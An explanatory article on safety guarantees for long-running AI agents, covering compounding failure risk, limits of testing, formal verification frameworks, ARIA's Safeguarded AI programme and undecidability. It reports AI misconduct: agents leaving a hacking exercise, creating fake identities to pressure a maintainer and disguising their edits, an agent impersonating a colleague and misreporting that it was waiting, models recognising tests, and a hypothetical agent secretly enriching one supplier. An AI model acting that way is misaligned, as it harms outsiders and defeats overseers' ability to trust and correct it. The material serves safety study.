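# Safety guarantees for long-running AI agents: verified plans, resource limits and the meaning of "provably aligned"

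## What is a long-horizon AI agent, and how much can testing show about it?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting on the world outside it, for example by sending messages, running code, paying bills or editing files. A language model (a system that produces text) chooses the actions, and ordinary software carries them out. A long-horizon agent takes many actions over hours, days or weeks without approval of each one. Since nobody watches every action, some researchers want mathematical guarantees about what such agents will do. But most of what people know about agents today comes from testing, which means running an agent many times and counting what goes wrong. Some limits of testing are statistical and apply to any product. Others arise because a capable agent may notice that it is being tested.

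### The agent loop

A person states a goal. The model replies with a tool call, which is one action on the outside world, such as sending a payment or deleting a file. The software executes the call and returns the result to the model as text, and the model writes the next call. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the run reaches a limit on time or money. A model can take in only so much text at once, so on long tasks the software periodically has it replace the record of its earlier work with a summary, a step engineers call compaction.

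Suppose a small firm has an agent pay forty supplier invoices from an account that holds €20,000. The *state* at any moment is everything that matters about the situation: the balance, the open invoices, the files on the disk and the agent's notes. The *trajectory* is the full sequence of states, actions and results. The *horizon*, T, is the number of steps over which a guarantee should hold. If each invoice takes three steps (read it, pay it, file it), T is 120.

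A *specification* is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what must or must not happen. The firm's might require that no invoice is paid twice, that money goes only to suppliers on an approved list, and that the balance never falls below €1,000. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, split a specification into four parts: a condition G that the final state must meet, a set I of invariants, a set A of authorised actions and a budget B. The agent completes the task if G holds at the end. It completes the task within policy only if every action it took was also in A and every invariant held where it applied. If the agent pays all forty invoices but also sends €300 to a fraudster, it has met G but broken the policy. If it stops at invoice 12 and asks a person for help, it has not met G, but it may have ended safely.

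An *invariant* is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The €1,000 floor becomes one if the software refuses any payment larger than the balance minus €1,000. The floor holds at the start and no step can break it, so it still holds after 120 steps or 12,000. Much of the appeal of proof for long tasks is that the argument does not weaken as T grows. But the proof depends on a *world model*, a mathematical description of how actions change the environment. In this world model, only payments lower the balance. If the bank also charges a monthly fee, the balance can fall to €990 even though the proof contains no mistake.

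A verifier is a program that checks actions or plans against a specification. It is *sound* if it never approves anything that violates the specification, and *complete* if it approves everything that meets it. A verifier that blocks every payment is sound but useless. One that requires €5,000 to remain in the account is sound for the €1,000 floor but incomplete, because it blocks many harmless payments.

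### How long agents can work alone

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, warns that this figure is "not the time an agent can work unattended". For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had worked for about seven hours on one job, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that model's horizon at about an hour and a half.

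Running time can be a poor measure of how much an agent does. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company whose task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for an answer. The run lasted 22 minutes and had 98 actions, but only the two that did the damage changed anything outside the agent.

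METR's horizon figures have climbed fast. In January 2026, the highest figure in its revised series was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. By March, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55 hours), according to the news site The Decoder. METR then added much longer tasks and published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. The length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold per year.

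The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

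A week of human work on METR's tasks is also not equivalent to a week of human work in an office. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates at 80% success with data OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work, and finds the estimates 33 and 41 times too long. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Agents do best when a program can check the answer. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* quotes one such case from Epoch, in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line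 software toolkit, a job Epoch thought would take an engineer weeks.

A time horizon is the wrong measure of safety because it records only whether the agent finished. An agent that gives up without doing any damage and one that deletes the customer database both score zero.

### How small risks add up

Suppose an agent makes one tool call a minute for a week, or 10,080 calls. Each call is safe with probability 0.999, and the calls are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance of another. The probability that the whole week is safe is 0.999 to the power 10,080, or about 4 in 100,000. In general, a run of T independent calls, each with failure probability p, is safe with probability (1 − p) to the power T. The table gives the chance of at least one failure.

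| Failures per call | One hour | One day | One week | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.8% | 76% | 99.996% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 13% | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.06% | 1.4% | 9.6% | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.006% | 0.14% | 1.0% | 4.2% |

Keeping the weekly risk to 1% therefore requires a failure rate of about one per million calls. This rate is low enough even if failures are not independent, because the probability that at least one call fails is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, which is just over 1% for a week's 10,080 calls.

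The highest weekly risks in the table are less secure, because they assume that calls fail independently. Suppose one week in a thousand goes wrong from the first call to the last, perhaps because the agent has misread the list of approved suppliers, and all other weeks are clean. Each call still fails with probability 0.001, but the weekly risk is 0.1% rather than 99.996%. A failure rate per call is therefore of very little use for estimating the risk of a long run unless we also know how the failures are correlated.

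They can also hang together in a worse way, when an early slip makes later ones more likely. The exact formula for a safe run is a product of terms (1 − h), one for each step, where h is the chance that the step fails given that everything before it was safe. Nothing keeps h constant. A mistake that is harmless at first can sit in the agent's notes and raise h for days. (Probability certificates, which are proofs that bound the risk of a whole run, have to control this product.)

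Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern in 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents work together. They had a language model read each run in full and mark where the error first entered. In the larger of their two collections, the median entry point was 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom came much later. In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept and reused the faulty information. In 68 runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7 of them. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

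The study covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents catch their mistakes and recover. No human has checked the markings, but 88 of the runs already had human labels of the decisive mistake, and the marked origin was within one step of the label in 59% of those. The runs were also short, with medians of 9 and 33 steps in the two main groups. Still, the study gives good reason not to treat steps as independent. A failure rate measured over an agent's first hour can't be used to estimate the rate on day five, when its notes may contain mistakes from the first four days.

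### What a clean test record establishes

If an agent fails in 1% of runs, the chance that n independent test runs all succeed is 0.99 to the power n, which falls below 5% at n = 299. So 299 runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate per run is below 1%. If one run fails, the tester needs 473 runs in total to reach the same conclusion. The number of runs needed is roughly inversely proportional to the failure rate being tested for, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and showing a rate below 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

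For week-long tasks, 299 runs amount to almost six years of agent time. A laboratory can run them in parallel, so the difficulty is mostly expense. Splitting the runs into short pieces wouldn't reduce the total. Showing that an agent fails less than once per million calls takes about 3 million calls without a failure, or 297 weeks' worth, and short pieces would miss every failure that takes days to develop. A 1% failure rate is also not very low for an agent in wide use, since a company that starts a thousand such runs could still see ten failures.

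The conclusion also depends on someone noticing every failure, because otherwise a failed run is recorded as a clean one. The test runs must resemble the runs the agent will face in use, and the count must restart from zero with each new version of the model. The same conditions apply to counts of an agent's side effects.

### Can anyone safely test a very capable agent?

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued in *Science* in 2024 that tests of long-term planning agents (LTPAs) cannot fully resemble real use. These agents plan over long periods far more effectively than people do. Humans who can switch such an agent off or withhold its reward could keep it from reaching its goal, so it has an incentive to deceive them or take control from them if it gets the opportunity. If a test offers a real opportunity, a dangerous agent may take it and cause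 a catastrophe during the test. If the test offers none, an agent clever enough to see this has a strong reason to behave well, so its good behaviour is no evidence of what it would do elsewhere. More runs do not help, because even 3 million clean runs in an environment the agent recognises are evidence only of how it behaves in that environment.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) quotes the conclusion of Cohen and colleagues that "regulators should not permit the development of dangerously capable LTPAs". Their argument assumes that an agent can reliably tell a test from the real situation and that its goals extend beyond the task at hand. A developer who doubts either assumption can accept the logic but deny that it applies to any model now on sale. Until recently, there was little evidence on either assumption from agents carrying out real tasks.

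The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an *Incident Report* in July 2026 on a hacking exercise it gave seven models in a simulated network. To see the models' full ability, AISI left the internet open to them and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the 122 runs the report describes, agents left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it proposed a malicious change to a public software project, created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone objected. A human reviewer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

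In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported a replay of the episode in simulation. During the original run, Mythos 5 had called the maintainer a simulated persona. The researchers edited the compaction summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then resumed the run just before the attack. With about four such edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet with sixteen edits it still went on attacking in every sample. When the researchers added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Most of the other models they tried also showed some gap between answers and actions, so an agent can pass a test made up of questions and then do what it has just condemned. Mythos 5 also called the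 maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, with no new evidence for the claim. Such drift over long runs makes it hard to infer the risk of a late step from the risk of an early one.

A second experiment put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rates were much lower for the newer Claude models, at 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. These models may behave better, but they also raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement reflects better conduct and how much reflects better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra's rate,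 by contrast, may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, because it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI interpret the improvement differently. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had declined across its production models and suspects that changes in training are responsible. There is some evidence of a real difference in the models' reasoning when they held back. Opus 5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as a captcha that kept it from opening an account. But this reasoning comes from the models under suspicion, and simulation alone will not settle the dispute.

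The episode fits the dilemma of Cohen and colleagues fairly well. The July exercise was informative because it was unsafe, while the October experiments were safe but lost some information. The loss was small for Mythos 5, which rarely mentioned a test and attacked anyway, and larger for the newer models. This suggests a problem that grows with capability and has already begun, though nothing here shows a model hiding a long-term plan. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was trying to finish its task.

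### What testing does well

The rules of the exercise did not forbid creating fake people to pressure a stranger. AISI acknowledges that the agents had no specific instruction against social engineering, because such instructions had not seemed necessary. A formal specification written in June might well have had the same gap, and a proof that the agents met it would not have ruled this behavior out. Testing can reveal failures like this one that no one thought to forbid.

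It also takes far fewer runs to show that an agent misbehaves than to show that it is safe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs. If the runs were independent, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its rate under those conditions was above 10%. The five models with no recorded violation had 44 runs between them, and even pooling those runs cannot exclude a rate of 6%. Independence is doubtful here too, since one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

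Tests can also identify a bad model before it does something bad in the world. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did unusually poorly on evaluations of related traits, such as biased reasoning and willingness to probe boundaries, though the company also stresses how hard it is to build evaluations that predict real-world behaviour. The unsafe side of the dilemma is partly an engineering problem. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, although tighter containment is easier for a model to notice.

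### Limiting the number of unsupervised steps

If nobody can show that very long runs are safe, a regulator could restrict their length. Osogami proposes to regulate agents by how many actions they take autonomously. Current rules tend to go by training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model; the EU's AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵ operations. Osogami objects that agents gain much of their ability from calculation at the time of use, which is harder to count than actions because many copies can work in parallel and store results for one another. The proposal assumes that developers can recognise and remove harmful single actions, and that a combination of a few actions is not much riskier than one. Nobody can be sure that the risk stays low over thousands or millions of optimised actions, so Osogami would prohibit such sequences. In its simplest form,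 the rule works by induction, allowing agents to take T actions in a row if experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions have very low risk.

The rule needs no world model and no view of the environment's state, which is a serious advantage in the open world. Its weakness is that it counts steps, which vary widely in how much they do. The agent that renamed itself Alex Turner took 98 actions, of which two mattered, and a developer can pack a long script into a single call. A pause after T steps also does little unless someone examines what the agent retains through the pause. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in the plan or the instructions, so the agent would have repeated it.

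The induction also depends on test results. "Very low risk" at T − 1 implies only "low risk" at T, so someone must gather new evidence at T before the limit can rise again. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure at each new length, and the agents may know they are being tested. In practice, a regulator would raise the limit in large jumps, each based on a guess that the longer runs resemble the shorter ones.

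## What could "provably aligned" mean?

A proof could replace the regulator's guess, but what it proves matters a great deal. People who call an AI agent "provably aligned" or "provably safe" may mean any of four claims. Two of them are about the agent's *policy* (the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation) or the procedure that produced that policy.

| Claim | Object of the proof | What the proof establishes | What it assumes |
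|---|---|---|---|
| Goal claim | The objective the agent pursues | Pursuing this objective is good for the people the agent serves | The agent really has this objective, and the mathematics describes people's preferences correctly |
| Policy claim | The agent's policy and a world model | Over T steps, the policy breaks the specification with at most a stated probability | The world behaves as the model allows |
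| Action claim | The software that executes the agent's actions | The software never executes an action that breaks a stated rule, whatever the agent wants | Every action goes through this software, and the rule covers the harm that matters |
| Method claim | A training procedure or design | Agents made this way have a stated property, with a bounded error | New situations resemble those in training |

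The firm's €1,000 floor is an action claim because the software enforces it whichever payments the agent chooses. A policy claim about the same agent might be that it pays a fraudster within 120 steps with probability at most 1%. A proof of that claim must account for the agent's choices, which a very large neural network produces, and for how often fraudsters write in and how convincing they are. A goal claim requires a mathematical description of what the firm wants and evidence that the agent pursues it.

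Method claims come from learning theory, which studies when a program that learns from examples will do well on new ones. Suppose a program considers a million rules for spotting fraudulent invoices and keeps one that makes no mistake on n past invoices. A rule that errs on more than 1% of invoices has at most a 0.99 to the power n chance of making no mistake on n random ones. There are at most a million such rules, so the chance that any of them makes no mistake is at most a million times that, which falls below 5% at n = 1,673. With that many examples, we can be 95% confident that the chosen rule errs on at most 1% of new invoices. A tester needed only 299 clean runs to reach the same conclusion about one agent because that agent was fixed in advance, whereas here the program picks its rule after seeing the data. An error rate of 1% still means a 33% chance of at least one mistake in forty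 invoices. The theorem also assumes that new invoices come from the same source as past ones, and a fraudster who studies the firm will deliberately break that assumption.

### Obeying every rule with the wrong goal

Suppose the invoice agent's real aim is to enrich one approved supplier, Brandt. It pays Brandt's invoices on the day they arrive and delays paying Brandt's competitors until they stop delivering. It also emails Brandt that nobody at the firm checks the amounts. Brandt sends larger invoices, and the agent pays them. Each payment passes the software's check against the firm's three rules: the supplier is on the approved list, the invoice is new and the balance stays above €1,000. So the action claim is true even though the goal claim is false. The firm could cap the amounts or extend the rules to emails, but the agent would still have whatever choices the new rules left open.

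The proof still limits the loss. The account started with €20,000, so Brandt can take at most €19,000 if no more money comes in. But a firm that uses an agent for months will keep topping up the account, and each top-up increases the possible loss even though no rule is broken.

Good goals don't guarantee good actions either. An agent whose goals exactly match the firm's may still pay an invoice twice because a compaction summary left out the first payment.

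### Russell's "provably beneficial" machines

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was an early user of this vocabulary. His slides for *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017) start from the premise that AI systems will eventually make better decisions than people. In *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), he wrote that the usual way of building AI, which is to give a machine a fixed objective, is a mistake because people can rarely write down what they want completely and correctly. A capable machine with a slightly wrong objective may try to stop anyone from interfering.

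In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes machines that pursue human preferences without initially knowing what they are. The machines would treat human behaviour, including commands and requests, as evidence of those preferences. The mathematical form is an *assistance game*, in which a human and a robot both try to maximise the same payoff function, but only the human knows it. The robot starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each payoff function the human might have, and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act.

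"Beneficial" here means only that, under certain assumptions about the prior, the human can expect to do no worse on average with a robot that solves the game than without it. One assumption is about which preferences the prior includes. Updating multiplies each starting probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero. If the invoice agent starts out certain that the firm does not care about paying small suppliers early, no number of hints will change that.

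Russell also cites a theorem that such a robot has an incentive to let people switch it off. He describes the incentive as "positive" in slides on the website of the Future of Life Institute (2019), but as "nonnegative" in the 2022 essay. The later claim is weaker because the incentive could be zero.

These are goal claims about an idealised machine that solves the game. They apply to a language model only if someone shows that it behaves like such a machine. Russell acknowledges other gaps. People don't act on their preferences consistently, and a machine that assumed they were perfectly rational would conclude that a losing chess player wanted to lose. An action may affect many people who want different things. Preferences also change, so it is unclear whether the machine should serve a person's 2022 preferences or their 2035 ones. The machine might also gradually change people's preferences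 into ones that are easier to satisfy. This last problem looks especially serious for a long-horizon agent, since working for someone for months gives it many chances to change what that person wants.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's provably safe systems

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that even the most intelligent AI cannot prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. People can therefore demand a proof that a program or recommended action is safe, and check the proof themselves without trusting the system that wrote it. Finding a proof may mean searching an enormous number of strings of symbols, but checking one is quick. A checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, takes only 300 lines of code.

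Tegmark and Omohundro's basic building block is *proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy a specification. They would add hardware that runs only programs with such proofs, and "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks a physical action against a rule before a device takes it. Further contracts would control who may change the rules. They give the example of terrorists who use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it by drone. The design software, the data centre's chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any of these points.

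This is the action claim on a very large scale, and most of it concerns the world around the AI. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. People would use neural networks to discover algorithms and proofs, then deploy ordinary code.

The guarantee then depends on the specification, which they want humans to control, with AI assistance. They write that anyone who wants an AI that never lies should make that a requirement and run only versions that provably obey it. Such a proof requires a formal definition of lying. They recommend starting with properties that are much easier to state, such as a rule that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

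### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) brought these lines of work together a year later, with Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro among its 17 authors. It defines a guaranteed safe system by four mathematical objects: a policy π, a world model m, a specification ψ and a verifier V.

The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the agent observes. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model. For the invoice agent, this could be the probability that all the firm's rules hold for 120 steps. The verifier computes that number, or a range that contains it, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted set, say 0.99 and above. Ideally, the public would deliberate and decide how much risk to permit. The world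 model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and be conservative where it cannot be exact.

The model returns a set of distributions because some probabilities are unknown. If nobody knows how likely the bank is to charge a fee, the model includes both possibilities without weighting them, and the verifier must show that the policy is acceptable either way. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way: the modeller lists what a clerk might do without trying to predict which the clerk will choose. But if the modeller is cautious enough to include the clerk adding a fraudster to the approved suppliers, perhaps no useful policy will pass verification.

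**World models.** The framework ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 has no world model, and the assumptions are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a black-box simulator. Level 2 is a learned distribution over causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature. At level 3, human experts audit the causal models in full. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a faithful simplification of physical law. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

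Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers. In messier settings, a language model could write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is readable code with explicit random choices. A learning system could also weigh many candidate theories by how well they fit the data. This guards against being confidently wrong in new situations, but computers can usually only approximate the calculation. One system can use a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of its customers.

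**Specifications.** The scale for specifications runs from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete encoding of everything people might want in every context. Hand-written rules for narrow properties are at level 3 and are routine in engineering. "Harm" is much harder to define, and a stand-in that tracks it well in ordinary situations may stop doing so once a powerful system optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues describe several ways forward. A logical formula could use a neural network to recognise the difficult concept, or AI could draft the specification in parts for people to audit. A program could learn the specification from human behaviour, though even unlimited data often fit several different sets of preferences. Specification writers can also choose a condition that is sufficient for safety but not necessary, and accept that it will forbid some harmless acts. Russell's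 assistance game is also a possible source of specifications, so a proof that an agent benefits its user could become one kind of policy claim.

**Verifiers.** Levels 1 to 5 of the verifier scale are ordinary testing and automated searches for failures. Levels 6 and 7 would cover every possible input if they ran forever. Dalrymple and colleagues consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough. A level 8 verifier can run for a limited time and report how much it has not covered. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. For formal proofs, the framework treats level 9 as sufficient, since people need to understand only the checker. AI would do most of the proof search, perhaps with systems that learn little besides mathematics and computer science.

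The guarantee holds in the real world only as far as the model is right, and critics doubt that anyone can build good enough models of open settings. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven to meet its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 1 in 1,000, this bound is 89% for the 120 steps of the invoice task but close to zero for a week of one call a minute, as it is for the agent that fails once per thousand calls. The true probability may be higher, and a wrong model need not lead to harm, but even a correct proof offers very little assurance for long runs if its model is often wrong.

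The framework therefore allows an operator to certify an agent for a shorter period, after which the agent must pass verification again or go into a safe mode. While the agent runs, a monitor would compare observations with the model, and a trustworthy backup system would take over if they disagreed.

### The gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's joint first author, was also planning a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only if a certificate shows that it is safe enough. Human experts and specially trained AI models would first write the world model and the specification, with people reviewing every change. A training procedure would then turn a powerful general model into a decision-making network that is easier to verify. Other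 models would search for a certificate that the network's chance of causing an unsafe trajectory is below a stated limit, for every starting condition in a stated family. A small, formally verified program would check the certificate, and only a network whose certificate passed would be used. If verification failed, the examples that violated the specification could be used for further training.

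In Dalrymple's sample specification, the verifier compares two versions of the world model under the same chance events, one in which the AI controls the system and one in which the AI does nothing. The probability that someone is harmed in the first version but not in the second must be below 1 in 10,000.

This gate is applied once, before deployment, and supports a policy claim. Dalrymple also describes a gate that works during the run. Before each action, the verifier must certify that a simple backup controller could very likely still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. The safety argument is inductive, because the previous check already certified that the backup could very likely reach safety from the current state. For the invoice agent, the backup could be to freeze all payments.

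Neither gate requires the AI to have good goals. In a 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple said the idea was never to prove that some AI is safe. He compared unsafe AI to uranium, which becomes usable inside a well-engineered containment vessel. To prevent an agent from exploiting choices that the rules leave open, as happened with Brandt, he would add enough tie-breaking criteria to the specification, perhaps fifty, that only one answer is best, and require the AI to prove that it has found that answer. The AI then could not, for example, hide a message in an engineering design. Dalrymple guesses that tasks which allow such specifications generate 5% to 12% of GDP, so the method would exclude most of what people want from agents.

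### What happened to the Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA backed the programme with £59 million. The original thesis aimed to refute three sceptical claims: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that training AI to meet such a specification would not be economically competitive, and that nobody would use the result. Each claim had its own technical area. The first would build languages and tools for models, specifications and proofs, the second would do the machine learning, and the third would apply the results to problems such as balancing electricity grids. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine teams were working on applications.

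Dalrymple also had a political aim. He hoped scientists worldwide would agree that developers could restrict frontier AI to use inside systems with quantitative guarantees, reach an acceptable level of risk in under 15 years, and meanwhile still earn more than 5% of what unconstrained AI could yield. In his simplified game-theoretic model, the major players could then agree to this approach, and none would gain by abandoning it.

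ARIA cut the machine-learning area first. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple said he would probably have selected no team for the area's main phase. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the capabilities he had wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to tooling. It then dropped a planned call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical systems such as power grids, and turned to cybersecurity. Existing application projects could run to their scheduled end. Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser.

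Ammann's new thesis of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, gives two reasons for the change. AI had progressed faster than expected, which led to the move of the £18 million. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme would now try to make society more resilient. The programme has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from the containment of AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices.

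ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page says rapid progress ended up "falsifying" one of the programme's original hypotheses, that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. It uses that word for no other hypothesis. This seriously weakened the original plan, because a gatekeeper protects people only from systems whose operators use it. Ammann calls a consensus "less likely", but Dalrymple is much more pessimistic. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he still thinks the approach is technically feasible, but no longer thinks it is politically feasible to get all the major players to adopt such methods, partly because China is trying to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking machines.

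ARIA says it is as convinced of the programme's vision as before and that the core mission, a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI, has not changed. Ammann still wants a common language for models that combine known and unknown probabilities, and still gives a limit on harm relative to doing nothing as an example of a specification. Power grids and supply chains remain on the list for later. The programme has neither refuted nor conceded the three sceptical claims. Work on the first continues, but ARIA cancelled the area meant to answer the second, and whether anyone will use the results is now being tested mainly in cybersecurity.

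The change also affects what the certificates cover. In the original plan, the central product was an autonomous AI system with its own certificate. Much of the new work aims to certify things that AI agents make, such as secure software. If an agent spends a week writing a firewall and proves it correct, the proof covers the firewall but not what the agent did during the week.

Even then, some trust is still needed. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and leaves open whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. A checker will reject a false proof, but it cannot detect that an AI assistant has quietly weakened the specification. People have to catch that themselves, and AI increasingly helps to write the specifications they are checking.

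## Does undecidability rule out proofs of safety?

Gatekeepers and certificates depend on a verifier, and some researchers argue that no verifier can be good enough, however clear the specification. Their arguments go back to a theorem Alan Turing published in 1936. The strength of these arguments depends largely on whether a result about all possible programs applies to the particular program an engineer wants to certify.

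### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The *halting problem* is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops when run on that input. Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose such a program, D, existed. We could then write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses D to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. G loops forever if D's answer is yes and stops if it is no. When G is given its own text, it therefore loops if D's answer is that G stops, and stops if D's answer is that G loops. D is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem *undecidable* if no program can answer it correctly in every case.

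Because the halting problem is undecidable, so is the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary agent is safe. For any program Q, we can build an agent that runs Q, does nothing else while Q is running, and pays a fraudster if Q stops. This agent misbehaves exactly when Q halts, so a verifier that could sort every agent into safe and unsafe would also solve the halting problem. *Rice's theorem*, from 1953, shows more generally that every property of what a program computes is undecidable, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is shorter than 100 lines.

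An ordinary-looking program can be hard to prove safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program never opens the safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had settled as of November 2026. Pérez-Acle ran it for a million steps, checking even numbers past two million, and the safe stayed shut. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but that doesn't prove the program safe either.

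If the program opens the safe, anyone watching will eventually see it, but no amount of watching can show that it never will. A rule that every supplier must eventually get an answer is even harder to check. A supplier who is waiting may still get an answer, and answering one supplier doesn't show that the program will answer the next, so watching can't, in general, confirm or refute compliance. Pérez-Acle therefore advises requiring visible actions, such as publishing a signed statement before acting, because a finite record can show whether the agent took them.

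In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the same reduction to an agent's goals. They construct systems that each simulate a program and switch goals if the program halts, so no algorithm can decide for every such system whether it will keep its goal forever. They conclude that people must check systems while they run. That may well be good advice, but the theorem doesn't show that every system needs it. For example, it is trivial to prove that an agent that contains no Q and has no access to the bank account will never pay a fraudster.

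### Models that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no verifier can check every possible model, and propose building models that one can check. They assume a judge function that takes a model's input and output and returns true if the output is acceptable. Designers would start with a few parts that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, which yields an unlimited number of models with the property.

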